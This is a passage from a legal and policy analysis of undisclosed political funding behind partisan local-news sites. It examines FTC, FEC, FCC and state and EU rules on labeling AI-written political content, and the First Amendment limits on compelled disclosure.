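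If the clients did pay, the FTC's rules might apply to part of the site. The Endorsement Guides name PR firms as a kind of intermediary, and they define a product to include an industry. A story promoting movie theaters on behalf of theater owners could be a disguised ad. But the article on pharmacy benefit managers concerned legislation, and other articles favored Republican Senate candidates, including Dan Sullivan. Those look like political speech. If the super PAC operates the site, election law would require a disclaimer on all of it.

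### Independence as a claim about a product

The FTC could apply Section 5 to a news outlet without classifying its articles as ads by treating the outlet itself as the product. Suppose a for-profit company charges $8 a month for a local news site and advertises it as "independent, with no political backers", while a political group pays most of the site's costs. The company has made a false statement about its product to get people to subscribe, and many subscribers would presumably have refused had they known.

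One strength of this argument is that the subscription offer is ordinary commercial speech even if the articles are not, and courts do not protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC would compare a statement about funding with the company's bank records, without having to decide whether the articles were accurate, balanced or well written. Punishing a false statement is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than ordering every outlet to name its funders.

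The word "independent" by itself would be much harder to judge, because an outlet might use it to mean that it belongs to no chain, that no party controls it, or that its owner leaves the editors alone. FTC staff considered a smaller case of this problem, in which a media company's website reviews films from a studio the company owns. They said the company misrepresents nothing if the critics really are independent. To apply that answer to Courier Newsroom, the FTC would have to find out how much Courier's funders influence its editors, which would require internal emails, drafts and perhaps testimony from reporters.

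Critics of this approach would reply that it makes a federal agency a judge of the press. Presidents choose the commissioners, and an agency that can demand an outlet's records can harm it without winning a case. In May 2025, for example, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in an investigation of advertising boycotts. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on the social network X. That dispute did not involve false claims of independence, but an agency looking for a reason to investigate a hostile newsroom could easily use such a claim.

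The critics have the stronger argument about vague words. Their argument is weaker when a publisher makes a specific false statement about its money, such as "we accept no funding from political groups", to sell subscriptions. A rule limited to such statements would be defensible, but it would catch very few pink slime sites. Most of them are free to read, and although the FTC has pursued free online services before, it would find it harder to show that a false claim affected a consumer's choice about a product. An operator could also avoid the rule by deleting the funding claim and keeping its newspaper-like name.

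## Laws that require AI-made political content to be labeled

Most American laws and proposals on AI in politics concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. They would leave most machine-written articles on pink slime sites without an AI label, because an article praising Dan Sullivan isn't a deepfake even if a language model wrote all of it. A New York bill on AI-written news would require labels on many of these articles, but as of early November 2026 the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. The European Union already has a rule that covers text, though publishers can avoid the label with fairly little effort.

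| Measure | Covers written text? | Only paid ads? | Exempts news? | Who must comply | AI label on a machine-written pink slime article? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEC guidance (2024) | Yes | No | No | Candidates, their agents and people raising money | No. It bans a kind of impersonation and requires no labels |
| Federal proposal on broadcast ads (2024) | No, only what stations air | Yes | It reaches only ads | Radio and television stations | No |
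| California's AB 2839 (2024) | No | No | It had some exemptions | Anyone who knowingly and maliciously distributes the content | No, and a judge struck it down |
| New York's FAIR News Act (awaiting the governor) | Yes | No | No, news is its target | Not stated, presumably the publisher | Often, if a language model wrote it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) (in force) | Yes | No | Yes, if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | The publisher that uses the AI | Only if the publisher doesn't use the exemption |

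### The FEC declines to write a rule

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. On September 19, 2024, it decided not to write a rule, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The commissioners voted three to one against a new rule, with two abstentions, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a report from AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. They then voted five to one to issue guidance instead.

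That guidance, the Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the ban "technology neutral", meaning that someone can break it with AI, a forged signature or an ordinary lie. The ban covers only two kinds of misrepresentation. A federal candidate or a candidate's agent may not falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may solicit money by falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party.

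The FEC's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation normally doesn't cover a pink slime site. The Alaska Navigator poses as a newspaper, and One Nation isn't a candidate. The ban might apply if the site asked for donations in Sullivan's name without his permission, but the site would then face a penalty rather than a requirement to label its content. By its own terms, the FEC's guidance on AI also creates no new duties and isn't binding, even on the FEC.

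The FEC's disclaimer rules are also technology neutral, so an article needs the same "paid for by" notice whether a person or a program wrote it. One advantage is that nobody has to define AI or prove that someone used it. But the disclaimer statute covers only who paid for a communication and whether a candidate authorized it. It gives the FEC no obvious power to require a second notice about how the communication was made, so a federal AI label on political ads would probably need an act of Congress.

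### Broadcast ads and Congress

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, went further than the FEC in the summer of 2024. By a 3–2 party-line vote it put forward the Federal Communications Commission's *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024). As Pillsbury's *FCC Artificial Intelligence Political Advertising Disclosure Requirements* explains, the proposal would have worked in three steps:

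1. The station asks everyone who buys a political ad whether the ad contains AI-generated content.
2. If it does, the station airs a disclosure immediately before or during the ad.
3. The station also notes the use of AI in its political file, the record it keeps of political ad purchases.

The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidate ads. If One Nation had turned its fentanyl article into a television ad with an AI-generated voice, viewers would have learned that the ad used AI, even if it contained no express advocacy. The proposal would not have required a disclosure on the article itself, because the FCC has no authority over websites or social media.

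Brendan Carr, a Republican, was one of the two dissenters. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (Carr, 2024), he accused the FCC of echoing a Democratic Party initiative and regulating political speech at "the eleventh hour". He now chairs the FCC, which does not appear to have adopted the proposal and seems unlikely to do so under him. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) describes a different plan he announced in December 2025, for a possible federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state rules, but it concerns the models, not political ads made with them.

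In 2024 Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced a bill to require AI labels on political ads on any platform. It would have covered the online ads that the FCC's proposal left out, but it lapsed when that Congress ended, and Congress does not appear to have passed a replacement. The bill also applied only to ads, so One Nation's Facebook ads might have needed a label, but the articles they linked to would not have.

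### California's deepfake laws

Many states have passed their own laws on AI in elections. When the FCC made its proposal, most of these laws covered only deceptive AI content in political ads, according to Pillsbury. California's laws were broader, and the court rulings on them are the most important so far.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on political deepfakes on September 17, 2024. The first, AB 2839, banned any "person, committee, or other entity" from knowingly and maliciously distributing an election communication with certain "materially deceptive content", according to the official digest quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. People who shared such content could be sued, but satirists could post deepfakes if they labeled them. The second law, AB 2655, required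 large online platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued the day Newsom signed the laws. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X also challenged California's rules. Judge John Mendez ruled for the challengers on both laws in August 2025.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 first. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the decision on August 6, before he had issued his full reasons. According to The Washington Times (2025), he found that the law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. That ground matters to any state that wants platforms to police pink slime, because it applies whether the content is true, false or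 satirical.

Three weeks later, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections but found that the law wasn't the least restrictive way to do it. "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content," he wrote. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) adds that he faulted the law both for censoring speech and for compelling it. The label was part of that compulsion, since satirists had to say they were joking to comply with the law.

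California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed their briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers on Kohls's side. The challengers defend the Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 and argue that the law also violates the First Amendment because it singles out political content. The appeals court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

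Neither law posed much legal risk to pink slime operators. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) describes AB 2839 as dealing with AI-generated audio and video. The California Courier might have broken the law by publishing a fake recording of a candidate admitting to a crime, but AB 2839 wouldn't have applied to an article written by a language model that made the same false accusation. The law was also mainly a ban, which satirists could avoid by labeling their content. It didn't require labels on all AI-made political content.

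### New York's bill on AI-written news

New York's legislators instead chose to regulate news, whether or not it concerns an election or candidate. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

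The bill defines news media as any publication or programming that provides news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment reports. A site doesn't have to be independent, professional or honest to qualify. Pink slime operators tell the FEC that they are news organizations because that frees them from campaign finance rules, but in New York the same description would subject them to the labeling requirement. The bill also covers anything "accessible within the state", which on its face includes the Alaska Navigator, though New York might have trouble enforcing a label on a site written for Alaskans.

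The bill would not cover Metric Media's template stories, however, because it defines generative AI as self-supervised models that imitate the structure and characteristics of the data they receive. Self-supervised models, such as language models, learn patterns from large amounts of raw data. A program that inserts gas prices into blanks does not learn, so the 20,000 gas-price articles that Royal and Napoli counted would need no label. Metric Media would have to label its stories only if it replaced its templates with a language model.

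Operators who do use language models can avoid the requirement in another way, because the bill exempts any content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright law protects only what a human created. An article published exactly as a model wrote it probably isn't eligible, but one that an editor has thoroughly rewritten probably is. Many articles fall between the two, and copyright may protect only the human contribution to them. The bill doesn't specify whether these partly eligible articles are exempt, so an operator could have an employee rewrite the headline and first three paragraphs and argue that the whole article is exempt.

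Even without the copyright exemption, editors would have to decide what "substantially" means. Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, asks in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) whether a newsroom may use a language model to polish grammar but not for research. She also doubts that a regulator could work out how much AI went into each article. It would help that the attorney general, who would enforce the law, could issue subpoenas. The Wire by Acutus left an "AI interviewer" in its public code, but other operators will probably be more careful.

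The bill doesn't specify who must add the label. Its wording puts the duty on the content itself, which "shall conspicuously imprint" the notice. A court would presumably hold the publisher responsible, since the publisher controls the page. A funder who only ordered an article would have a good argument that the law doesn't apply to them.

The penalties are $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't settle whether a court should treat every unlabeled story as a separate offense. If a court did, the Cedar County Ledger, the imaginary site with one employee and forty AI-written stories a day, could owe $1,000 + (39 × $5,000) = $196,000 for one day's output. Most of that sum would be for stories about school enrollment and sports, and at most $10,000 would be for the two that praise a Senate candidate. A court could also order the site to stop publishing without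 labels.

The bill would not require disclosure of political funding to readers, and the legislators did not intend it to. Its findings mention false content, plagiarism and the preservation of human news work. Unions of journalists, writers and actors support it. Earlier versions would also have required human oversight of AI systems and protection for journalists' sources, but the final bill requires only the label.

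Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the state would force news outlets to take a position in a public controversy by making them announce their use of one technology and not others. He also worries that officials could use court orders against outlets they dislike. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the burden would be heaviest for the smallest outlets. That criticism has some merit here, because a two-person newsroom that uses AI to summarize council meetings would need labels, while a rich political group that hires writers wouldn't.

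Governor Kathy Hochul must sign or veto the bill by December 31, 2026. It was one of 388 bills awaiting her decision on November 4, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement from NYPIRG, a public-interest group that wants her to sign it. The bill's large majorities in the legislature may not persuade her, since on November 20 she vetoed another bill that had passed almost unanimously. That bill would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that could also cover artistic work and raise constitutional problems.

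Hochul's record on labels is mixed. She has signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers. In January 2026 she also proposed that AI providers attach identifying data to the content their systems generate and that major platforms preserve it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). The FAIR News Act is narrower than the bill she vetoed, because it leaves out fiction and private conversations with chatbots. But courts protect news more strongly than advertising, so her constitutional worry could also apply to the Act.

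### The federal campaign against state AI laws

If Hochul signs the bill, New York may also have to defend it against the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025). It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. A compulsory AI label on news articles fits that description well. But the order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge.

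The order also required the FTC to explain within 90 days when Section 5's ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. The FTC published a draft on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The draft is titled "Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The public could comment until July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

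According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the draft treats an AI company as possibly deceiving its customers if it steers a system's output toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. In the case of pink slime, the user is the site's operator, not the reader. If One Nation asked a language model for a one-sided article about fentanyl and got one, the draft would not apply unless the AI company had secretly added a slant of its own.

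The draft also poses little threat to New York's bill, which would make a publisher put a notice above an article but would let the model's output stay the same. FTC policy statements are nonbinding guidance, and IAPP's *A View from DC*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, points out that they can't create new power to override state law. It predicts an "uphill battle" for the government if it asks a court to block a state law under Section 5. The Justice Department's task force is a more serious threat because it could make a First Amendment argument that press groups have already made against the bill.

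### The European rule for AI-written text

European law already does roughly what New York's bill proposes. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for deepfakes and text. The definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna, three lawyers in Malta. Under the second duty, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it "to inform the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is AI-generated. An article about a candidate's record on fentanyl would qualify, whether or not anyone paid to promote it.

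The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU had just postponed other parts of the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, but Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date. The exception is Article 50(2), which requires the makers of AI systems to mark what their systems generate. Makers of systems already on the market before August 2 got more time, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the extension doesn't apply to the other transparency duties.

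According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, publishers don't have to label text they generated before August 2, though the European Commission would like them to. Authorities in each member state do most of the enforcing.

Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act joins these two conditions with "and". ComplianceHub.Wiki also treats both as required, but Massa and colleagues summarize them as alternatives, either of which would be enough.

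The exemption makes sense for an ordinary newspaper. If an editor checks a story and the paper answers for its mistakes, it matters less to readers whether a reporter or a program wrote the first draft. If every article that began with AI needed a label, much of the news would soon carry one, and readers would learn little from it about the quality of an article.

But a partisan publisher could use the exemption just as easily. If the Cedar County Ledger moved to Europe, its owner could name its single employee as editor and accept editorial responsibility in the company's name. The employee would open each article before publication, click "approve" and keep a log. At a minute each, the day's forty stories would take forty minutes, and the site could then publish all of them without an AI label.

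A strict regulator might decide that a minute is too short for a real review and refuse to count checks as hasty as those at The Wire by Acutus. The owner could respond by having the employee spend five minutes on each political article and publish fewer sports stories.

A stricter definition of review still wouldn't address partisanship, because the exemption doesn't require the reviewer to be independent. A party's press officer could read an AI-written article carefully, correct every error, sharpen its attack on the other candidate and approve it, and the article would qualify. Article 50(4) doesn't address who paid for the article, though the EU has separate rules on paid political advertising.

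The exemption might still help regulators find someone to question about a site like the California Courier, which names no owner and whose staff don't answer questions. To qualify, the site would need a person or company to hold editorial responsibility. It would have to identify them if a regulator asked why its articles had no labels, though readers might never see the name.

### Two articles about the same race

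Suppose a 501(c)(4) advocacy group that is not a political committee wants to help a Senate candidate, so it pays a local news site $5,000 to run a favorable article. A freelance reporter interviews three people and writes every word herself. The article praises the candidate's work on drug crime but never urges anyone to vote for him, and the site presents it as ordinary news.

In the next county, two editors own an independent news site funded by subscriptions. They give a language model the transcript of a debate between the Senate candidates, and it writes a report. One of the editors reads the report, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged.

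The table shows how New York's bill would apply if it became law and both sites were accessible in the state. It also shows what Article 50(4) would require if the sites were in Europe.

| | Human-written article, secretly paid for | AI-written article, independent outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paid for by" notice under federal election law | None, because there is no express advocacy | None |
| AI label under New York's bill | None | Yes, at the top of the page |
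| AI label under Article 50(4) | None | Probably none, because an editor reviewed it and the outlet takes responsibility |
| What the reader would still not know | That anyone paid, who paid, and where the payer got the money | Whether anyone checked the report, what the model worked from, and that no political group paid for it |

A New Yorker who read both articles would see a notice only on the independent outlet's report. However readers react to that notice, it would give them no reason to be suspicious of the paid article.

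If a super PAC had paid for the article, election law would probably require a disclaimer naming the PAC, whether a freelancer or a language model wrote the article.

If the advocacy group replaced the freelancer with a language model and the site published the model's article unchanged, New York would require the same AI label that appears on the debate report, but no other disclosure would change. Readers would know that software had written both articles, but not that a political group had paid for one of them.

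## What the First Amendment allows the government to compel

Congress or a state could require disclosure of who paid for articles like these, but the law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts usually let governments require people who spend heavily on elections to identify themselves, and often their largest donors too. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a news outlet publish something or that end anonymity outside elections.

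### Four Supreme Court decisions

Courts judge election disclosure laws by a test called exacting scrutiny. In the Ninth Circuit's *No on E v. David Chiu* (2023), a case about San Francisco's political ads, the judges applied it in three steps:

1. The law must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest.
2. That interest must be strong enough to justify the actual burden on speech and on people's freedom to support a group.
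3. The law must be narrowly tailored to the interest, although it need not be the least restrictive law that would work.

Most restrictions on political speech face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and usually the least restrictive means. Disclosure laws face an easier test because they don't limit how much anyone can say or spend.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted three reasons for making people disclose campaign money. Disclosure tells voters where the money comes from, deters corruption, and helps officials detect violations of other election laws. Informing voters is the reason that matters most for pink slime. The Court also allowed for exemptions when a group shows a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would expose its donors to threats, harassment or reprisals.

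By contrast, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) struck down a disclosure requirement. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a local school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on campaign literature. The state argued that names inform voters and deter fraud. The Court found the first interest too weak because most readers learn very little from a private citizen's name. It took fraud more seriously, but the law covered truthful leaflets as well as false ones. The Court distinguished laws that require reporting of campaign spending, which it called "a far cry from compelled self-identification on all election related writings". A pink slime article is hard to classify under this distinction because it is both a piece of writing and something a political group has paid for.

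In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court freed corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules. Citizens United wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton and argued that the government could demand disclosure only for express advocacy or its equivalent. The Court disagreed, because voters benefit from knowing who is behind a message about a candidate when an election is near. The Constitution therefore appears to allow Congress to require a notice on paid online promotion of One Nation's fentanyl article in October, even though the article never asks for a vote. Current law doesn't require one.

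The Court made the test stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of donors who gave more than $5,000 in a year. Some of the donors had faced bomb threats and stalking. The Court accepted that policing charity fraud was important but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that goal and collecting this information from every charity, because investigators rarely used it. Only three justices fully endorsed exacting scrutiny for all disclosure laws, but a majority agreed that the test requires narrow tailoring. In 2023 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that the decision had "tightened our review of disclosure laws".

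### Putting donors' names on the ad

The federal disclaimer names only the payer, but some states and cities also require donors' names on the ad itself.

Rhode Island requires groups that spend at least $1,000 a year on election messages to name their five largest donors on many of those messages. Two nonprofits that planned mailings about local referendums challenged the law. The First Circuit upheld it in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), largely because of its limits. The law covers only donors of $1,000 or more and applies for a limited time before an election. Donors can also avoid being named by refusing to let the group spend their money on election messages.

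The nonprofits argued that the notice was redundant because the state already published the donors' names. The First Circuit replied that a notice on the ad gives readers an "instantaneous heuristic" for judging a group whose name is uninformative, but the court warned that a state's power to demand donors' names is not "limitless". Rhode Island's definition of an independent expenditure excludes news stories, editorials and most internet communications, so the judges did not have to decide whether a state could require the notice on material that claims to be news.

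San Francisco goes further by requiring an ad to name the committee's three largest donors of $5,000 or more and, if one of them is itself a committee, that committee's two largest donors. This rule addresses a problem with pink slime money, which often passes from its original source through another group.

The committee that challenged the rule had raised $15,000 from three groups. Its notice would have had to name Arthur Rock, who had given $350,000 to one of them, and "David Chiu for Assembly 2022", a campaign fund that had given to another, a Democratic club. Chiu was by then the city attorney, and the committee was suing him. Naming his fund illustrates the main objection to these notices, which is that readers might assume everyone named supports the message. According to the Cato Institute's *No on E v. Chiu*, which opposes the rule, the club withdrew its support from the committee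 for that reason.

The Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule. It saw no evidence that voters would be confused, and it found that local committees often concealed their real donors behind misleading names. Nine judges dissented when the court declined to rehear the case. Judge Collins objected to the size of the notices, which by the committee's estimate would fill 35% of a five-by-ten-inch ad and 23% of a letter-sized mailer. The same court had struck down a health warning that took up 20% of soda ads, which get less protection than political speech. That is a strong argument against long notices, but a short notice with a link to the rest would largely answer it. The Supreme Court declined to hear either the Rhode Island or the San Francisco case.

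Wyoming's law fared worse. A gun-rights group, Wyoming Gun Owners, ran a radio ad that called one state candidate a "champion" and attacked his opponent as "pathetic". The law required the group to name donors of more than $100 whose gifts "relate to" the ad. The group kept its money in two accounts, one for online gifts and one for mailed gifts, and couldn't match any donor to any ad. Wyoming suggested that the group name everyone who had given more than $100 during the election cycle.

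In *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray*, the Tenth Circuit accepted that voters had an interest in knowing who funded Wyoming Gun Owners, even though the group's name made its views obvious. But the court found that the state's disclosure law was not narrowly tailored, because Wyoming's approach would expose donors who might have wanted to support a different candidate or none. The court suggested requiring groups to name only donors who had earmarked their money for election messages.

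Limiting disclosure to earmarked donations would make a law easier to defend but also very easy to avoid, as the FEC's narrow donor rule was before a court struck it down in 2018. An opt-out instead puts the burden on donors, whose names may be published unless they keep their money out of election messages.

New Mexico uses an opt-out, and the Tenth Circuit upheld its law in September 2025. The law can require a group to name large donors to its general fund if the group pays for messages that merely mention a candidate shortly before an election. The challenger, the Rio Grande Foundation, wanted to mail voters a scorecard of legislators' votes, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports the foundation.

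The Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Rio Grande Foundation v. Oliver* (2025). Judge Eid dissented, pointing out that New Mexico's law can reach gifts made 22 months before an election, when a donor may have no idea that the group will mention a candidate. A shorter period would answer that objection. New Mexico at first declined to answer the foundation's appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the public docket, *Rio Grande Foundation v. Maggie Toulouse Oliver* (2026). The Court then asked it to respond, which usually means that at least one justice is interested, and scheduled the appeal for its conference on September 28, 2026. State courts have also been hearing such challenges. Arizona's highest court mostly upheld a donor law in June, according to Christie (2026), *Arizona Supreme Court upholds anti-'dark money' disclosure law*.

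### Why the test for commercial notices doesn't carry over

The government has much more freedom to require notices in commercial advertising. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel an advertiser to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the notice is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

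The Court limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court found that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. That requirement failed too, even though it concerned a plain fact about the centers themselves. California hadn't shown that it was solving a real problem, and it required the notice in as many as 13 languages, which could drown out a center's own message.

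"One Nation paid for this article" is also a plain fact, but the Court's reasoning in *Zauderer* was about people selling something, who have little constitutional interest in hiding accurate information about it. *McIntyre* shows that political speakers can have a strong interest in staying silent about themselves. Courts therefore uphold "paid for by" notices on political ads only if they pass exacting scrutiny.

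The Rhode Island nonprofits argued that *NIFLA* also made donor notices unconstitutional. The First Circuit rejected the comparison because a group that names its funders isn't promoting something it exists to oppose.

### When the publisher has to speak

Maryland tried to get information about online political ads from the sites that carried them. Its 2018 law required publishers to post each buyer's identity, the amount paid and the names of anyone who controlled the buyer, and to keep the records for a year after the election, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019). The law covered sites with more than 100,000 monthly visitors, according to the American Booksellers Association, so it reached many newspapers as well as social networks.

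*The Washington Post* and other newspapers sued over Maryland's law regulating online political ads, and in December 2019 the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court unanimously upheld an order protecting them from it. Judge Wilkinson wrote that the law "forces news publishers to speak in a way they would not otherwise", according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court finds Maryland law regulating online political ads violates First Amendment* (2019). He also worried that publishers would refuse political ads to avoid the burden, as Google had already done in Maryland.

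The court applied exacting scrutiny to Maryland's law without deciding whether a stricter test applied, according to the law firm Wiley's *Washington Post Wins Legal Challenge Against Maryland's Political Disclosure Law*. The law failed even under exacting scrutiny because it fit its purpose poorly. Maryland wanted to stop foreign interference like Russia's in 2016, but the Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid social media posts, which the law didn't cover.

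The Maryland Appellate Blog's *Breaking News the Sky Is Falling* (2020) criticizes *Washington Post v. McManus* and notes that none of the plaintiffs wanted to buy political ads. The decision is therefore mainly about the burden on publishers, and it gives much less support to a funder who wants to stay hidden. One Nation both funds and publishes the Alaska Navigator, so requiring its name on an ad for the site would not force an uninvolved newspaper to speak for someone else. Metric Media could make better use of *McManus* when it runs articles for clients, although a company that writes a client's article to order is hardly in the same position as a newspaper selling ad space.

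### The newspaper law of 1912

Congress once required newspapers to publish almost exactly the information that pink slime sites leave out. The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 required newspapers and magazines that used the cheap second-class postal rate to publish sworn statements naming their editors, owners and major creditors. If anyone paid them to print an editorial or other reading matter, they had to mark it "advertisement".

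Publishers argued that the law violated the freedom of the press, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913). The Court treated the requirements as conditions on a subsidy, because Congress charged these publications far less postage than other mail.

Both requirements are still in federal law, but they don't apply to a site that exists only on the web, because it doesn't use the postal rate. They probably don't apply to most of the unsolicited papers Metric Media has mailed either. The rate is now generally for publications that readers subscribe to or request, and a paper sent to every house in a swing district usually goes as ordinary marketing mail.

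Congress could rewrite the 1912 law to cover websites, but *Lewis* would then offer little support, because there would be no subsidy to attach the conditions to. The decision also predates most modern First Amendment law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized.

A state could instead require an ownership statement as a condition of some other benefit, such as a tax credit for local newsrooms. The Court has held that governments can't use such conditions to control what people say outside the program being funded, but a statement about who owns the subsidized newsroom would probably be acceptable. In practice, though, One Nation doesn't need a tax credit for the Alaska Navigator and could avoid the requirement by declining it.

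### Anonymity and voters' information

In her dissent, Judge Eid defends anonymous political speech with examples from the country's founding. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the Constitution as "Publius". The Continental Congress refused to make a newspaper editor reveal who had attacked it under the name "Leonidas", reasoning that this would violate freedom of the press. Eid also cites testimony from the Rio Grande Foundation's president that donors to similar groups had faced boycotts and online harassment. Donors who expect such treatment may stop giving, and groups with unpopular views would lose the most.

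The Supreme Court again showed concern for donors in April 2026, when it unanimously held that a subpoena for donor records had itself harmed a group's freedom of association. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the names, phone numbers and workplaces of donors to First Choice, a group of pregnancy centers that opposes abortion. He wanted to ask a sample of the donors whether they had wrongly believed that the centers provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026). The ruling let First Choice go to federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains. The Court did not decide whether New Jersey could eventually get the names, but a state attorney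 general who demands a pink slime funder's donor list should now expect an early challenge in federal court.

On the other side, voters often judge a political message by its source. An article praising Dan Sullivan's drug policy means one thing from an Alaskan reporter and another from a Washington group allied with his party's super PAC. Judges have accepted for fifty years that voters are entitled to weigh that difference. (Some scholars doubt that disclosure does voters much good. Sherman (2024), in *No on E v. Chiu*, makes that argument on behalf of two professors.)

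Pink slime also differs from the anonymous writing in Eid's examples. Publius's readers could tell that the author was using a pen name to argue for something. A reader of the Peach State Post gets a false impression of the source, because the site looks like an independent newspaper. This makes it hard to sympathize with One Nation's wish to keep its name off an article. Its donors have a better claim to anonymity, since they may face harassment whether or not the group is honest with readers. A sensible law would therefore always require disclosure of the group that pays and of its large donors, but not of its smaller ones.

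### Testing three possible laws

The three model laws below would address different parts of the problem.

| Model law | Who must comply | What readers would see | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor notice | Anyone who spends at least $10,000 a year promoting articles that name a federal candidate | The payer and its three largest donors of $10,000 or more | On paid online promotion and mass mailings to the candidate's voters, in the 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary |
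| Ownership statement | Every website that publishes news | The site's owners and anyone who provides at least a tenth of its money | All the time |
| AI label | Anyone who publishes text about a candidate or ballot measure | A statement that AI wrote the text | Whenever AI wrote most of it |

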